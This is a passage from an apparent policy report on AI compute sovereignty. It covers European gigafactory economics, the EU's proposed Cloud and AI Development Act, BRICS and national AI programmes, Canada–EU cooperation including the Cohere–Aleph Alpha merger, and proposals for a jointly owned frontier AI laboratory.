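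Electricity is expensive in much of Europe, but its price matters less than the cost of chips. A 150-megawatt site running at full load uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That costs about $131 million at Europe's average price of around 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against $46 million at the roughly 3.5 cents that a developer pays in northern Norway. Over five years the difference is more than $400 million, which is a serious handicap for a company selling computing time but small compared with €5.9 billion of equipment. A quick grid connection may be worth more than a low electricity price, since chips lose value while they sit without power.

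The public contribution is small next to what the hyperscalers spend. Google's $6.4 billion plan for Germany alone is larger than the most the EU might pay all seven gigafactories. The public money is meant to attract investors, and a signed customer does reduce their risk. But the firm public commitment for phase 1 is about €2 billion, including the states' half, so investors must decide on sites costing €4 billion or more without knowing whether phase 2 will have a budget.

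Their greatest uncertainty is who will buy the remaining two-thirds of the computing time, because European start-ups can already rent Nvidia chips from hyperscalers. But Lupa.cz reports that Multiverse and the German company Polarise have agreed to take tens of megawatts from the Czech site. Financial feasibility counts for 40 percent of a bid's quality score, so EuroHPC can reject projects with no credible customers. The easiest way to fill a site quickly is to lease much of it to an American cloud company, and EuroHPC's rules allow that in the hope that European users will take over more of the site later. The European owners could find new tenants when the lease ended, but until then Europe would have gained less independent capacity than the chip count suggests.

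### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Governments could provide some of the missing demand by buying from European companies, and the Cloud and AI Development Act would encourage them to. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Synergy. The act, proposed in June 2026, would grade cloud services by their independence from foreign control and use those grades in public purchasing.

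The Commission had already tried grading cloud services in its own purchases. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework with five levels for a €180 million tender. At the lowest level, a company outside the EU controls the service completely. At the second, EU law applies, but Europeans would struggle to enforce it. At the third, EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies are allowed. At the fourth, foreign companies may have only marginal control. At the highest, Europeans control everything and no critical component depends on outsiders. Bidders had to reach a minimum level in each of eight areas, such as jurisdiction, data and the supply chain.

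Grades handle some services better than a simple nationality test does. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. An American court would find it harder to demand data from S3NS than from Google, but S3NS needs Google's updates. A ministry might reasonably accept this arrangement for tax records but refuse it for military planning. The effect of the Act will therefore depend on which grade each kind of purchase requires. Providers that rely on American processors could not easily reach the top level of the 2025 framework, so a law requiring that level for every purchase would leave public buyers with almost no suppliers.

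The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the Act, and had not done so by early December 2026. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If the new law took half as long, it would enter into force in early 2028.

Governments have disagreed over this kind of preference before. When ENISA drafted an EU certificate for cloud security, France wanted its highest level to exclude providers subject to foreign law. Countries including the Netherlands and Ireland resisted, fearing higher prices and less choice, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and the French cloud company OVHcloud wanted to keep it, while many industry associations welcomed its removal. The June shutdown strengthens the French argument, because sceptics had thought such action by a foreign government unlikely.

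American cloud companies have the most to lose from the Act, and Washington may retaliate on their behalf. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral and SAP, in a dispute over other EU digital rules. Trade law is another difficulty, because the EU has signed a World Trade Organization agreement that opens much public purchasing to American bidders, with exceptions for security. EuroHPC JU declared that the agreement did not apply to the gigafactory tender, citing the need to protect essential EU infrastructure, but that reasoning is harder to apply to routine purchases such as a town council's email service.

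The Act could also make public services worse if officials had to wait for European products or accept weaker ones, a concern close to Vujčić's warning about delaying the use of AI. Contracts that a provider wins only because the law excludes its rivals are not evidence that customers prefer its service. They could still give a European provider the steady income it needs to add the services that private customers now go to Amazon for. But the provider might not use the money that way, since a company with guaranteed government customers has less reason to improve.

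## The BRICS, 2023 to 2026: joint statements, national programmes and divided alliances

The BRICS have no equivalent of the EU's gigafactory tender, which has detailed rules and at least some firm funding. Their leaders have agreed on wording about AI at every summit since 2023, but the group has no joint AI model, shared AI computer or common AI budget. Several members have built or bought a good deal of AI capacity on their own, much of it from American companies.

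### The study group and the Rio statement

The first joint step came in Johannesburg in August 2023. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Xi announced that the members would launch an AI study group "at an early date" within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, an existing telecommunications research body. He wanted the group to exchange information and develop "governance frameworks and standards with broad-based consensus". He raised AI in the security section of his speech, after discussing the war in Ukraine, not in the section on trade and growth.

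In Kazan in October 2024, the leaders again referred AI to the institute and backed a central role for the United Nations, according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Russia, which chaired the group that year, proposed ethics guidelines and a framework for governing data. Neither proposal appears in the report's list of documents on global AI governance, where the only joint BRICS text dates from 2025. In July 2024, China had launched its own institution, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, which is based in Shanghai and offers to match companies, transfer technology and train specialists.

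Brazil chaired the group in 2025 and made AI a main subject of the July summit in Rio de Janeiro, where BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said AI must not become "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The leaders asked for a UN-centred system in which developing countries have a real say, and affirmed each country's right to write its own rules and build its own capacity. They also wanted fair payment for copyright holders and protection for workers. They encouraged open-source development (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*).

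The firmest promises concern diplomacy. Members agreed to "coordinate efforts to promote our shared approaches" in international forums and to look for common positions on the UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel. No member promised funding, and the guidelines cover only non-military uses. In the summit's main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders presented the statement as support for "a constructive debate".

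The leaders were vague on safety. They asked for systems to help detect and prevent misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and for "a prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their main worry about AGI was that a few actors would control it and leave everyone else dependent on them. The statement sets no threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act and no specific duties for developers of powerful models.

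### What the leaders agreed in New Delhi

India took over the chair in 2026. Its summit adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September, after negotiators had worked around differences between Iran and the UAE over the war in the Middle East, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on 'scam compounds'* identifies the central AI commitment as a promise to implement the Rio statement. Since that statement has no deadlines and no body to check progress, a member can claim to be implementing it by doing almost anything. Most of the other technology items are proposals at various stages:

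| Subject | Leaders' wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Committed "to implement" the Rio statement | A commitment without a deadline or budget |
| Digital systems in general | Cooperation "towards a sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" | A shared aim |
| Submarine cable network | Continued dialogue "on voluntary basis" | A finished brief on requirements, and a feasibility study still under discussion |
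| Startup Innovation Fund | "Further consideration" | A concept with no capital |
| Repository of digital public infrastructure | "We note the proposal" | A proposal |
| Incubator network | "We welcome the establishment" | A network to link national start-up centres |

Mint (2026) published much of the wording. The phrase about self-reliance refers to digital and communications systems as a whole, and it does not specify whether each country or the group should become self-reliant. The difference matters because China is the only member that makes advanced AI chips in quantity, so a self-reliant BRICS would rely on China, which India would not want. Tuhu Nugraha, in an article summarised in Prokerala's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026), interprets the aim as national systems that remain under national control but can work together.

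The cable network would carry data directly between members, but it would not by itself give any of them more computing power. The start-up fund is a little more closely related to AI. It would try to raise public and private money on a voluntary basis (Srivastav, 2026, *Brics 2026*). *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026) described it as still conceptual. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was still proposing it on the second day of the summit, after the leaders had adopted their declaration. He told them that the world expected "concrete results from us, not just ideas and commitments" (Financial Express, *PM pitches for start-up fund, incubator network*).

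Smaller projects may get further because they need neither a shared computer nor much money. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) lists annual cybersecurity exercises for the financial sector and a planned centre for smart electricity grids. Modi also highlighted a network on digital agriculture. According to a joint statement from the members' science academies (INSA, 2026), farm AI in BRICS countries is already moving from pilot projects to advice services built on language models. The group could fund larger projects through its own lender, the New Development Bank in Shanghai. In New Delhi the leaders asked the bank to lend more in local currencies, but gave it no budget for AI.

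### India: cheap chips and models from scratch

The Indian government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private companies own most of the processors and the government subsidises the rent. A start-up or university pays about 65 rupees (less than 80 US cents) an hour for a processor, compared with the $2 that DeepSeek assumed when it calculated its training costs. According to Jiang et al., the programme had 38,000 processors in February 2026, when the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 at the AI summit in New Delhi. The processors are spread over many data centres, so no single developer can train a model on all of them.

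The government did reserve a large block for one company. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. With the same 35 percent utilisation as in the gigafactory estimate, the most that Sarvam could have done with them is:

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (1.57 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

This is about twice the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch with a focus on Indian languages. India therefore has developers who can carry out a full training run, while several Nordic teams have stopped doing full runs and adapt foreign models instead.

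India has done this without turning away American companies. Its government agencies run joint laboratories with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and in December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for Indian data centres, 14 times the Mission's whole budget. Jiang et al. describe this as trading access to the Indian market for technology. India also requires some sensitive data to stay in the country, but the CLOUD Act still applies to any held by an American company.

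### The UAE: the most computing power, under American conditions

BRICS membership did not prevent the UAE from giving up a Chinese supplier at Washington's request. The UAE joined in January 2024, and three months later Microsoft announced the $1.5 billion investment behind its partnership with G42. The Biden administration had insisted that G42 remove equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". A Microsoft executive later suggested that G42 would find it hard to go back, because moving between clouds and AI systems is expensive.

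In return, the UAE has gained access to more computing power than any BRICS member other than China has announced for a single company. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security conditions. By EuroHPC's scores, these would match about 159,000 H100s, well above the minimum for a large European gigafactory. They are part of a plan for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. According to Jiang et al., Emirati investors add contract clauses that set out what happens if US restrictions change. These clauses can settle who bears the loss if deliveries stop, but they cannot keep deliveries going.

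The UAE also trains models. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Chinese and American developers have since moved far ahead, and Emirati researchers have started to build on Chinese models.

Drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. European and Nordic sites have not yet had to consider whether their location makes them vulnerable.

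### Brazil: a larger budget, spread more thinly

Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 has a budget of 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), more than three times India's. About 60 percent is for helping companies innovate and only a quarter is for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer that the government hoped would rank among the five most powerful in the world. According to Jiang et al., the plan also supports data centres and local production of storage chips.

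Brazil works with both Chinese and American companies. The Chinese company Longsys invested 859 million yuan (about $120 million) in a São Paulo plant that packages and tests storage chips, the last stage of manufacturing. These chips hold data rather than train models, so the plant does more to reduce Brazil's dependence on imported electronics than its dependence on Nvidia. In 2024 Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais for cloud and AI services, and it runs free AI courses in Brazil with IBM. TikTok plans an even larger investment in a data centre in the state of Ceará, but the centre would mainly serve TikTok.

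The best-known Brazilian language models, Maritaca AI's Sabiá series, began in 2023 as foreign open models that the developers trained further on Portuguese text. Finnish researchers later used the same method for Poro 2. The method leaves developers dependent on foreign releases.

### Russia: models without a chip supply

Sanctions have kept Russia from legally buying advanced processors since 2022. According to Jiang et al., the state has responded by investing billions of roubles in domestic chips. A billion roubles is about $12 million, so the sums may be small by the industry's standards. The Elbrus-8C, one of the chips Jiang et al. name, is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI accelerator. Russia depended on TSMC to make it until TSMC stopped supplying the country.

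Russian buyers have found some chips elsewhere. In 2024 Bloomberg used trade records to show that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sold Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type that holds eight advanced AI processors each. The sale, which was unconnected to any BRICS programme, would amount to almost 9,000 processors. That would be more than Sarvam received and perhaps the largest known transfer of AI hardware from one BRICS member to another.

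Despite this limited supply, Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, produced GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters, and released it in preview in November 2025. The bank trained it from scratch using a design very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. In the same year, the search company Yandex instead started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family.

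Russia has therefore become fairly independent in AI models, mostly because it had no choice. But it is short of chips and has lost many skilled people, and Jiang et al. count emigration and restricted academic exchange among the main obstacles to its research.

### What China supplies

China's most useful contribution to the other members is open-weight models. Like Yandex, researchers in Abu Dhabi used Qwen as the base for a model, the reasoning model K2 Think, published in September 2025. In the month DeepSeek released R1, Vaishnaw announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, where the Chinese company would not receive users' data. None of these projects needed the BRICS, because anyone can download the models, and American companies also download Qwen.

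China is much less able to supply chips. In 2025 Huawei offered its Ascend processors to customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but reportedly only a few thousand of them. Chinese developers themselves have too few advanced processors, so China has few to export. Egypt is investing in AI parks with Chinese companies, in part to build a supply chain that Western export controls cannot reach, but that chain can supply only what Chinese factories can make.

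China also runs courses in digital skills and smart manufacturing for BRICS countries at an innovation centre in Xiamen, which awards a scholarship as well. The centre in Shanghai has a similar purpose. Training can create lasting ties to Chinese technology, because engineers tend to use the tools they learned on. But the American companies are doing the same on a larger scale. According to Jiang et al., Indian courses run with Google, Amazon and others have taught digital skills to millions of people.

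### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed an international AI body in 2025, and on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

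Six BRICS members signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. India, Egypt, Iran and the UAE are not on the published list. Iran's absence shows that not signing does not necessarily mean a preference for Washington. India had its own reasons for staying out. Pakistan, its main rival, is a founding member, and an organisation based in Shanghai would raise China's standing among the developing countries that India also wants to lead.

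WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes AI cooperation and governance in line with the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its aims are close to those of the Rio statement, but the signatories of that statement wanted the UN at the centre and warned against "fragmentation and duplication" of governance efforts, and six of them then founded WAICO as a separate body. They could reply that WAICO will support the UN, and Guterres's presence strengthens that argument. So far WAICO is a forum for governments, and Xinhua's summary of the agreement contains no pledge of chips, models or money.

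### India and the UAE join Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that three Nordic countries later joined. The UAE signed up in January 2026, a decision that Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* connects to the country's plans to make its economy less dependent on oil. The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026) said India would probably follow. India joined on 20 February, according to Roy's *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026).

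At least two BRICS members therefore belong to the American group, and neither signed the WAICO agreement. Pax Silica had 35 members by June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

India also signed a bilateral addendum with the United States. The Wire reported that both governments promised innovation-friendly regulation and conditions in which private companies can take the lead on AI. In the Rio statement, India and the others had instead emphasised "the fundamental and leading role of governments" in AI governance, but the two commitments are loose enough for India to keep both.

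In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put China, Russia and Iran in the most restricted of three groups of countries and limited chip exports to almost all the other BRICS members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a reversal because it is meant to give trusted partners access to the whole AI stack and so far has no licensing requirements.

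But membership does not guarantee access. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for Indians or Emiratis, though India and the UAE had been members for months.

In August 2026 a draft US letter reportedly described membership of WAICO and Pax Silica as incompatible. India and the UAE would lose nothing from such a rule, because they had stayed out of WAICO. It would be more awkward for Brazil and Indonesia, which signed in Shanghai and still buy much of their technology from American companies. The draft is not binding, but it would give any government that wants American chips a reason to hesitate before joining the Chinese organisation.

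### Chinese influence or a bargaining position

China benefits from the group. It hosts the joint AI centre, the development bank and WAICO, and its companies, which publish many of the best open models, gain when governments endorse such models. *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (Trivium China, 2025) likens the statement to Beijing's 2023 proposal for global AI governance. The two are similar, but Brazil chaired the negotiations in Rio, and it too had long wanted a stronger UN and more influence for developing countries. Workers' rights and payment for copyright holders were also closer to Brazil's concerns than to China's.

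The members' conduct is better evidence. If the BRICS mainly serves Chinese influence, India and Brazil should be moving their purchases, laws and alliances towards China. If the group helps its members bargain, they should be dealing with both the United States and China and getting better terms as a result.

India does not fit the first reading well. It buys American chips, trains its own models, has joined Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO. Even within the BRICS, it has set up its own centre for industrial skills alongside the Chinese one, and it promotes its digital identity and payment systems abroad through agreements with 24 countries. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) forecasts continued disagreement between the two countries over the group's purpose, even as relations improve. India still depends on China, though, and the Carnegie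 Endowment reports American concern about its "deepening technology dependencies" on Chinese products.

It is harder to show that the BRICS improved India's terms. India signed Pax Silica days after agreeing the outline of a trade deal with Washington, so it may have received something in exchange. But its 1.4 billion people and large supply of engineers would make it a valuable partner even outside the BRICS, and nothing in the deal can be traced to its membership.

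Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, welcomes Chinese investment and, as far as is publicly known, has not joined Pax Silica. Yet its data-protection law and draft AI law follow European models, and American companies provide much of its cloud computing and training. China has gained a diplomatic partner in Brazil but has not so far displaced the American suppliers.

Brazil's experience also suggests that the group can weaken a member's bargaining position when the other side would rather punish that member than win it over. While the leaders were meeting in Rio, Donald Trump threatened an additional 10 percent tariff on any country that aligned itself with what he called the anti-American policies of the BRICS.

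On balance, the bargaining reading describes India and Brazil better, but each bargains alone. China can gain more influence in countries such as Russia and Iran, which cannot legally buy American chips. Jiang et al., who favour closer cooperation, sort the members by their dependence on the West and find that these differences make it harder to buy chips jointly, share computers or develop alternatives together. India and the UAE would risk losing their supply of American chips if they shared them with Russia or Iran. A shared BRICS computer would therefore probably have to use Chinese chips, which members with access to Nvidia's have little reason to choose.

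## Canada and Europe in 2026: pooled resources and the case for a shared laboratory

Unlike the BRICS members, Canada and the EU states can all buy American chips. By early 2026 they also shared a grievance, as President Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. Over the next ten months, Canada and Europe agreed to share supercomputers and backed a merger of two AI companies. Researchers also debated a much larger project, a jointly owned laboratory that could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

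### From Davos to Munich

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described a rupture in the world order and argued that middle powers could build a new one (Carney 2026, *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*). He wanted "different coalitions for different issues", an approach he called variable geometry, according to the G7 Research Group. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) described escaping the reach of American technology companies and their government as an ambitious and vital task.

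Variable geometry allows Canada to share computers with Europe and still buy from Nvidia. But governments can easily leave a loose coalition, and a joint laboratory would need their money for years.

Canadian universities did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. American companies then bought the resulting ventures and hired the researchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. The same article shows how little Ottawa can do alone. The government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre in Alberta.

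Canada's first partner was Germany. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and training as aims, but gives no budget. It also mentions possible work with LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Finland later agreed to explore Finland joining the alliance, according to Digital Watch's *Canada and Finland set out sovereign technology and AI cooperation agenda*.

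### Cohere buys Aleph Alpha

The two ministers then backed a private deal. On 24 April the Toronto developer Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that had given up competing on large language models, for an undisclosed price. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* cites a German newspaper report that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent.

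A tenth of the merged company was a generous share for Aleph Alpha, judged by revenue alone. Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show less than €1 million, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. The merged company was worth about $20 billion in April, so a tenth would be worth about $2 billion. Cohere presumably wanted Aleph Alpha's researchers, its contacts in German ministries and its main backer, Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. Schwarz promised to put €500 million into Cohere's next funding round. It will also run Cohere's models on its cloud, STACKIT, and is building a German data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips.

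The companies signed the final agreement on 16 September. The merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees, according to Cohere (2026). In mid-November the merger was still in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

Both governments then sought a say in the company. On 29 October Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1.1 billion) in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere promised to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. It also promised that by 2030 it would create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country.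 At the rack price analysts gave in 2025, C$1.7 billion would buy about 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, leaving nothing for buildings or power. A machine with that many chips would be close to the smallest the EU will accept as a large gigafactory.

Ottawa has not disclosed the size of its stake. Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion from Canada, Schwarz, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Boursorama's *IA* (2026)). If the government pays the full C$1.6 billion at that price, it will own about 4.5 percent. Solomon says the deal gives Canada "a seat at the table", but a shareholder that small cannot outvote the others. Canada's influence will come mainly from the written commitments and its power to withhold later instalments.

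Germany chose a cheaper option. On 26 November its digital ministry confirmed that the government would buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1, with extensive special rights, and was considering a larger one (finanzen.at's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026)). Cohere would have to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. Canada has asked for much the same at home, so the two governments' interests could conflict if the company has to cut staff.

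Cohere gives buyers some protection from American pressure because they can run its models on their own machines, where no outsider can switch them off. But the company still has ties to the United States. Nvidia owns shares in Cohere and makes chips it depends on. Cohere also lists San Francisco among its headquarters, which could bring it within reach of the CLOUD Act. That risk is smaller for data that never leaves a customer's building.

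### The Alliance for the Future

On 30 October, the day after the Cohere announcement, Carney and the EU's leaders launched the "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on cloud services, computing, data, models and software. The most concrete result for AI was Canada's entry into EuroHPC, which has 14 supercomputers and 19 AI factories. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, the German machine that EuroHPC compares gigafactories with.

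Canada may later have computing power to share in return. It plans to build a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, about one and a half times the price of LUMI-AI in Finland, and Solomon told BetaKit that the machine could join the European network. He expects to name the project's lead organisation early in 2027. Canada and Europe will also take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable, because about 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States.

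Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed in September that Canada become the EU's first "associate member". Several governments objected, with Germany reportedly leading the resistance, and the leaders' final statement does not use the term, according to Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future* (2026). Instead, the two sides will define an "ever-closer association" by their 2027 summit (The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*). Carney's office still used the term "associate member" in its announcement, Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), though he had said the day before that the name did not matter. The label matters little for AI, because EuroHPC membership does not depend on it.

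The US objected to Canada's wider relationship with the EU rather than to shared computing. Before the summit, Trump suggested that the arrangement could be a "hostile act" and threatened Europe with tariffs if he judged it unfriendly, according to Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership*. A Canadian official replied that the closer relationship was not directed against the United States.

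The draft American letter of August, aimed at members of WAICO, could affect AI projects more directly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft objects to any "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's, and that it never names China. Officials could apply the same words to a Canadian-European project. Reuters, which reported the draft, could not determine whether the State Department would send it.

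### Leicht's $500 billion laboratory

Sharing supercomputers will not give Canada or Europe a model as good as the leading American ones. Days after the June cut-off, Anton Leicht, who works with the Carnegie Endowment, published *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on what such a model would take. He starts from the premises that the best AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States will not reliably sell it. If both hold, middle powers need a frontier laboratory of their own.

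He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the likeliest founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would get an open invitation, because he doubts that they would risk their security ties with Washington. His estimate for the first four years is about $500 billion:

| Item | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275 to 300 |
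| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they would forfeit at their old employers | 65 |
| Computers rented or taken over from public research until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid connections | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
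| Sum | 486 to 511 |

Chips are the largest and least certain item in the budget. Leicht assumes that the laboratory would need as much computing as one major American developer has already scheduled, and he says his numbers "might be off by a lot". Three million chips would fill about 136 gigafactories of the smallest size classed as large. The budget is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is affordable in principle. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, although it plans to spend the money over 12 years.

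The laboratory would be a private company led by about seven leading researchers and owned mainly by national governments. Each government would appoint a senior official, whom Leicht calls a "czar", to deal with the company, but these officials would have no part in technical decisions. Members would commit most of their money at the start and could not take it back. Leicht hopes the company could deploy a frontier model within two years of launch.

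Nvidia's chips are also the plan's main weak point, since Washington could ban their sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a ban by withholding things that American chip companies need, above all ASML's lithography machines. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the laboratory in its own interest. But TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so an embargo would first hurt Taiwan, which is outside the dispute. TSMC's existing machines would keep working for a time, so the pressure would build slowly. American export rules also cover some foreign-made chip equipment that uses American technology, so Washington could interfere with ASML's other sales.

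Leicht says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, meant to show that the idea fails because of what it would require. He predicts that "none of this will happen". He also suggests that money might not be enough, since xAI and Meta had chips and capital but struggled to keep up with the leaders.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, as Mistral tries to. He argues that a second-best model will not help if Washington blocks access to the best ones, and that importing the best ones is cheaper if it does not. His argument leaves out short or partial interruptions like the one in June, for which a second-best model is an adequate backup. He accepts that followers are useful for work with sensitive data and wherever the newest model is unnecessary. His argument is stronger for cybersecurity,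 where no older model could replace Mythos.

### With or without the United States

Earlier proposals differed on whether the United States should belong. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested an American-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States held about 61 percent of Intelsat at first, and its share fell as other countries used the satellites more. An American-led laboratory could use the best chips and researchers without fear of an embargo. But the United States shared ownership of Intelsat partly because a global network needed ground stations abroad, whereas American AI companies already reach foreign customers without sharing ownership. A minority partner would also depend on the American government, whose June order made no exception for allies.

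In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" that would not include the United States. The project would bring together European states and partners such as Canada, and would cost about €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Later that year, a group linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in a published blueprint that countries with money and good researchers but no frontier developer could pool these resources to build advanced models. The Brussels plan put more weight on research into trustworthy AI than on beating American companies to the next model, which partly explains why its estimated cost is lower than Leicht's. A member government would need to know which aim it was paying for, because €35 billion could support a good research institute but would fall far short of Leicht's estimate for a frontier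 developer.

### Modular sovereignty

In September 2026, Brookings proposed a different division of labour called "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool only the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing, testing and some datasets. National companies and governments would build their own applications on this common base, and everyone could still buy American products or adapt Chinese open models.

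Brookings recommends focusing on industrial AI, which is used in factories, robots and infrastructure, because American companies are less established there than in chatbots and office software. China is a stronger rival and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Since competing with China on price would fail, Brookings recommends hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecommunications, where buyers may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is. European, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers also have production data that American AI companies lack. Federated training lets competitors improve a common model without sharing their records, because each factory trains a copy on its own data and shares only the adjustments.

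The suggested starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, which is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned computer would have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. By EuroHPC's scores, that is roughly twice the minimum for a large gigafactory. Brookings concedes that the machine would leave Noetra dependent on American chips. The project does not expect its main robotics model until about 2030.

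Brookings expects modular sovereignty to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is closer to Leicht's figure than the word "modular" suggests. But the money would also pay for putting AI to use in industry, and some could come from existing budgets. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1 percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money planned for all the gigafactories. Governments would have to make binding commitments to buy, which the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act does not require.

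The two plans conflict over how to handle Washington. Leicht would use ASML as a threat, while Brookings fears that threats would provoke the confrontation the members want to avoid. It prefers stockpiles of chips and software that can move between suppliers. The Brookings plan is also less likely to fail completely, since a grid controller or a hospital model would be useful even if nothing else succeeded. But it would not give European defenders a model like Mythos, and a government that accepts Leicht's premises would find it inadequate.

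### What made CERN and Airbus work

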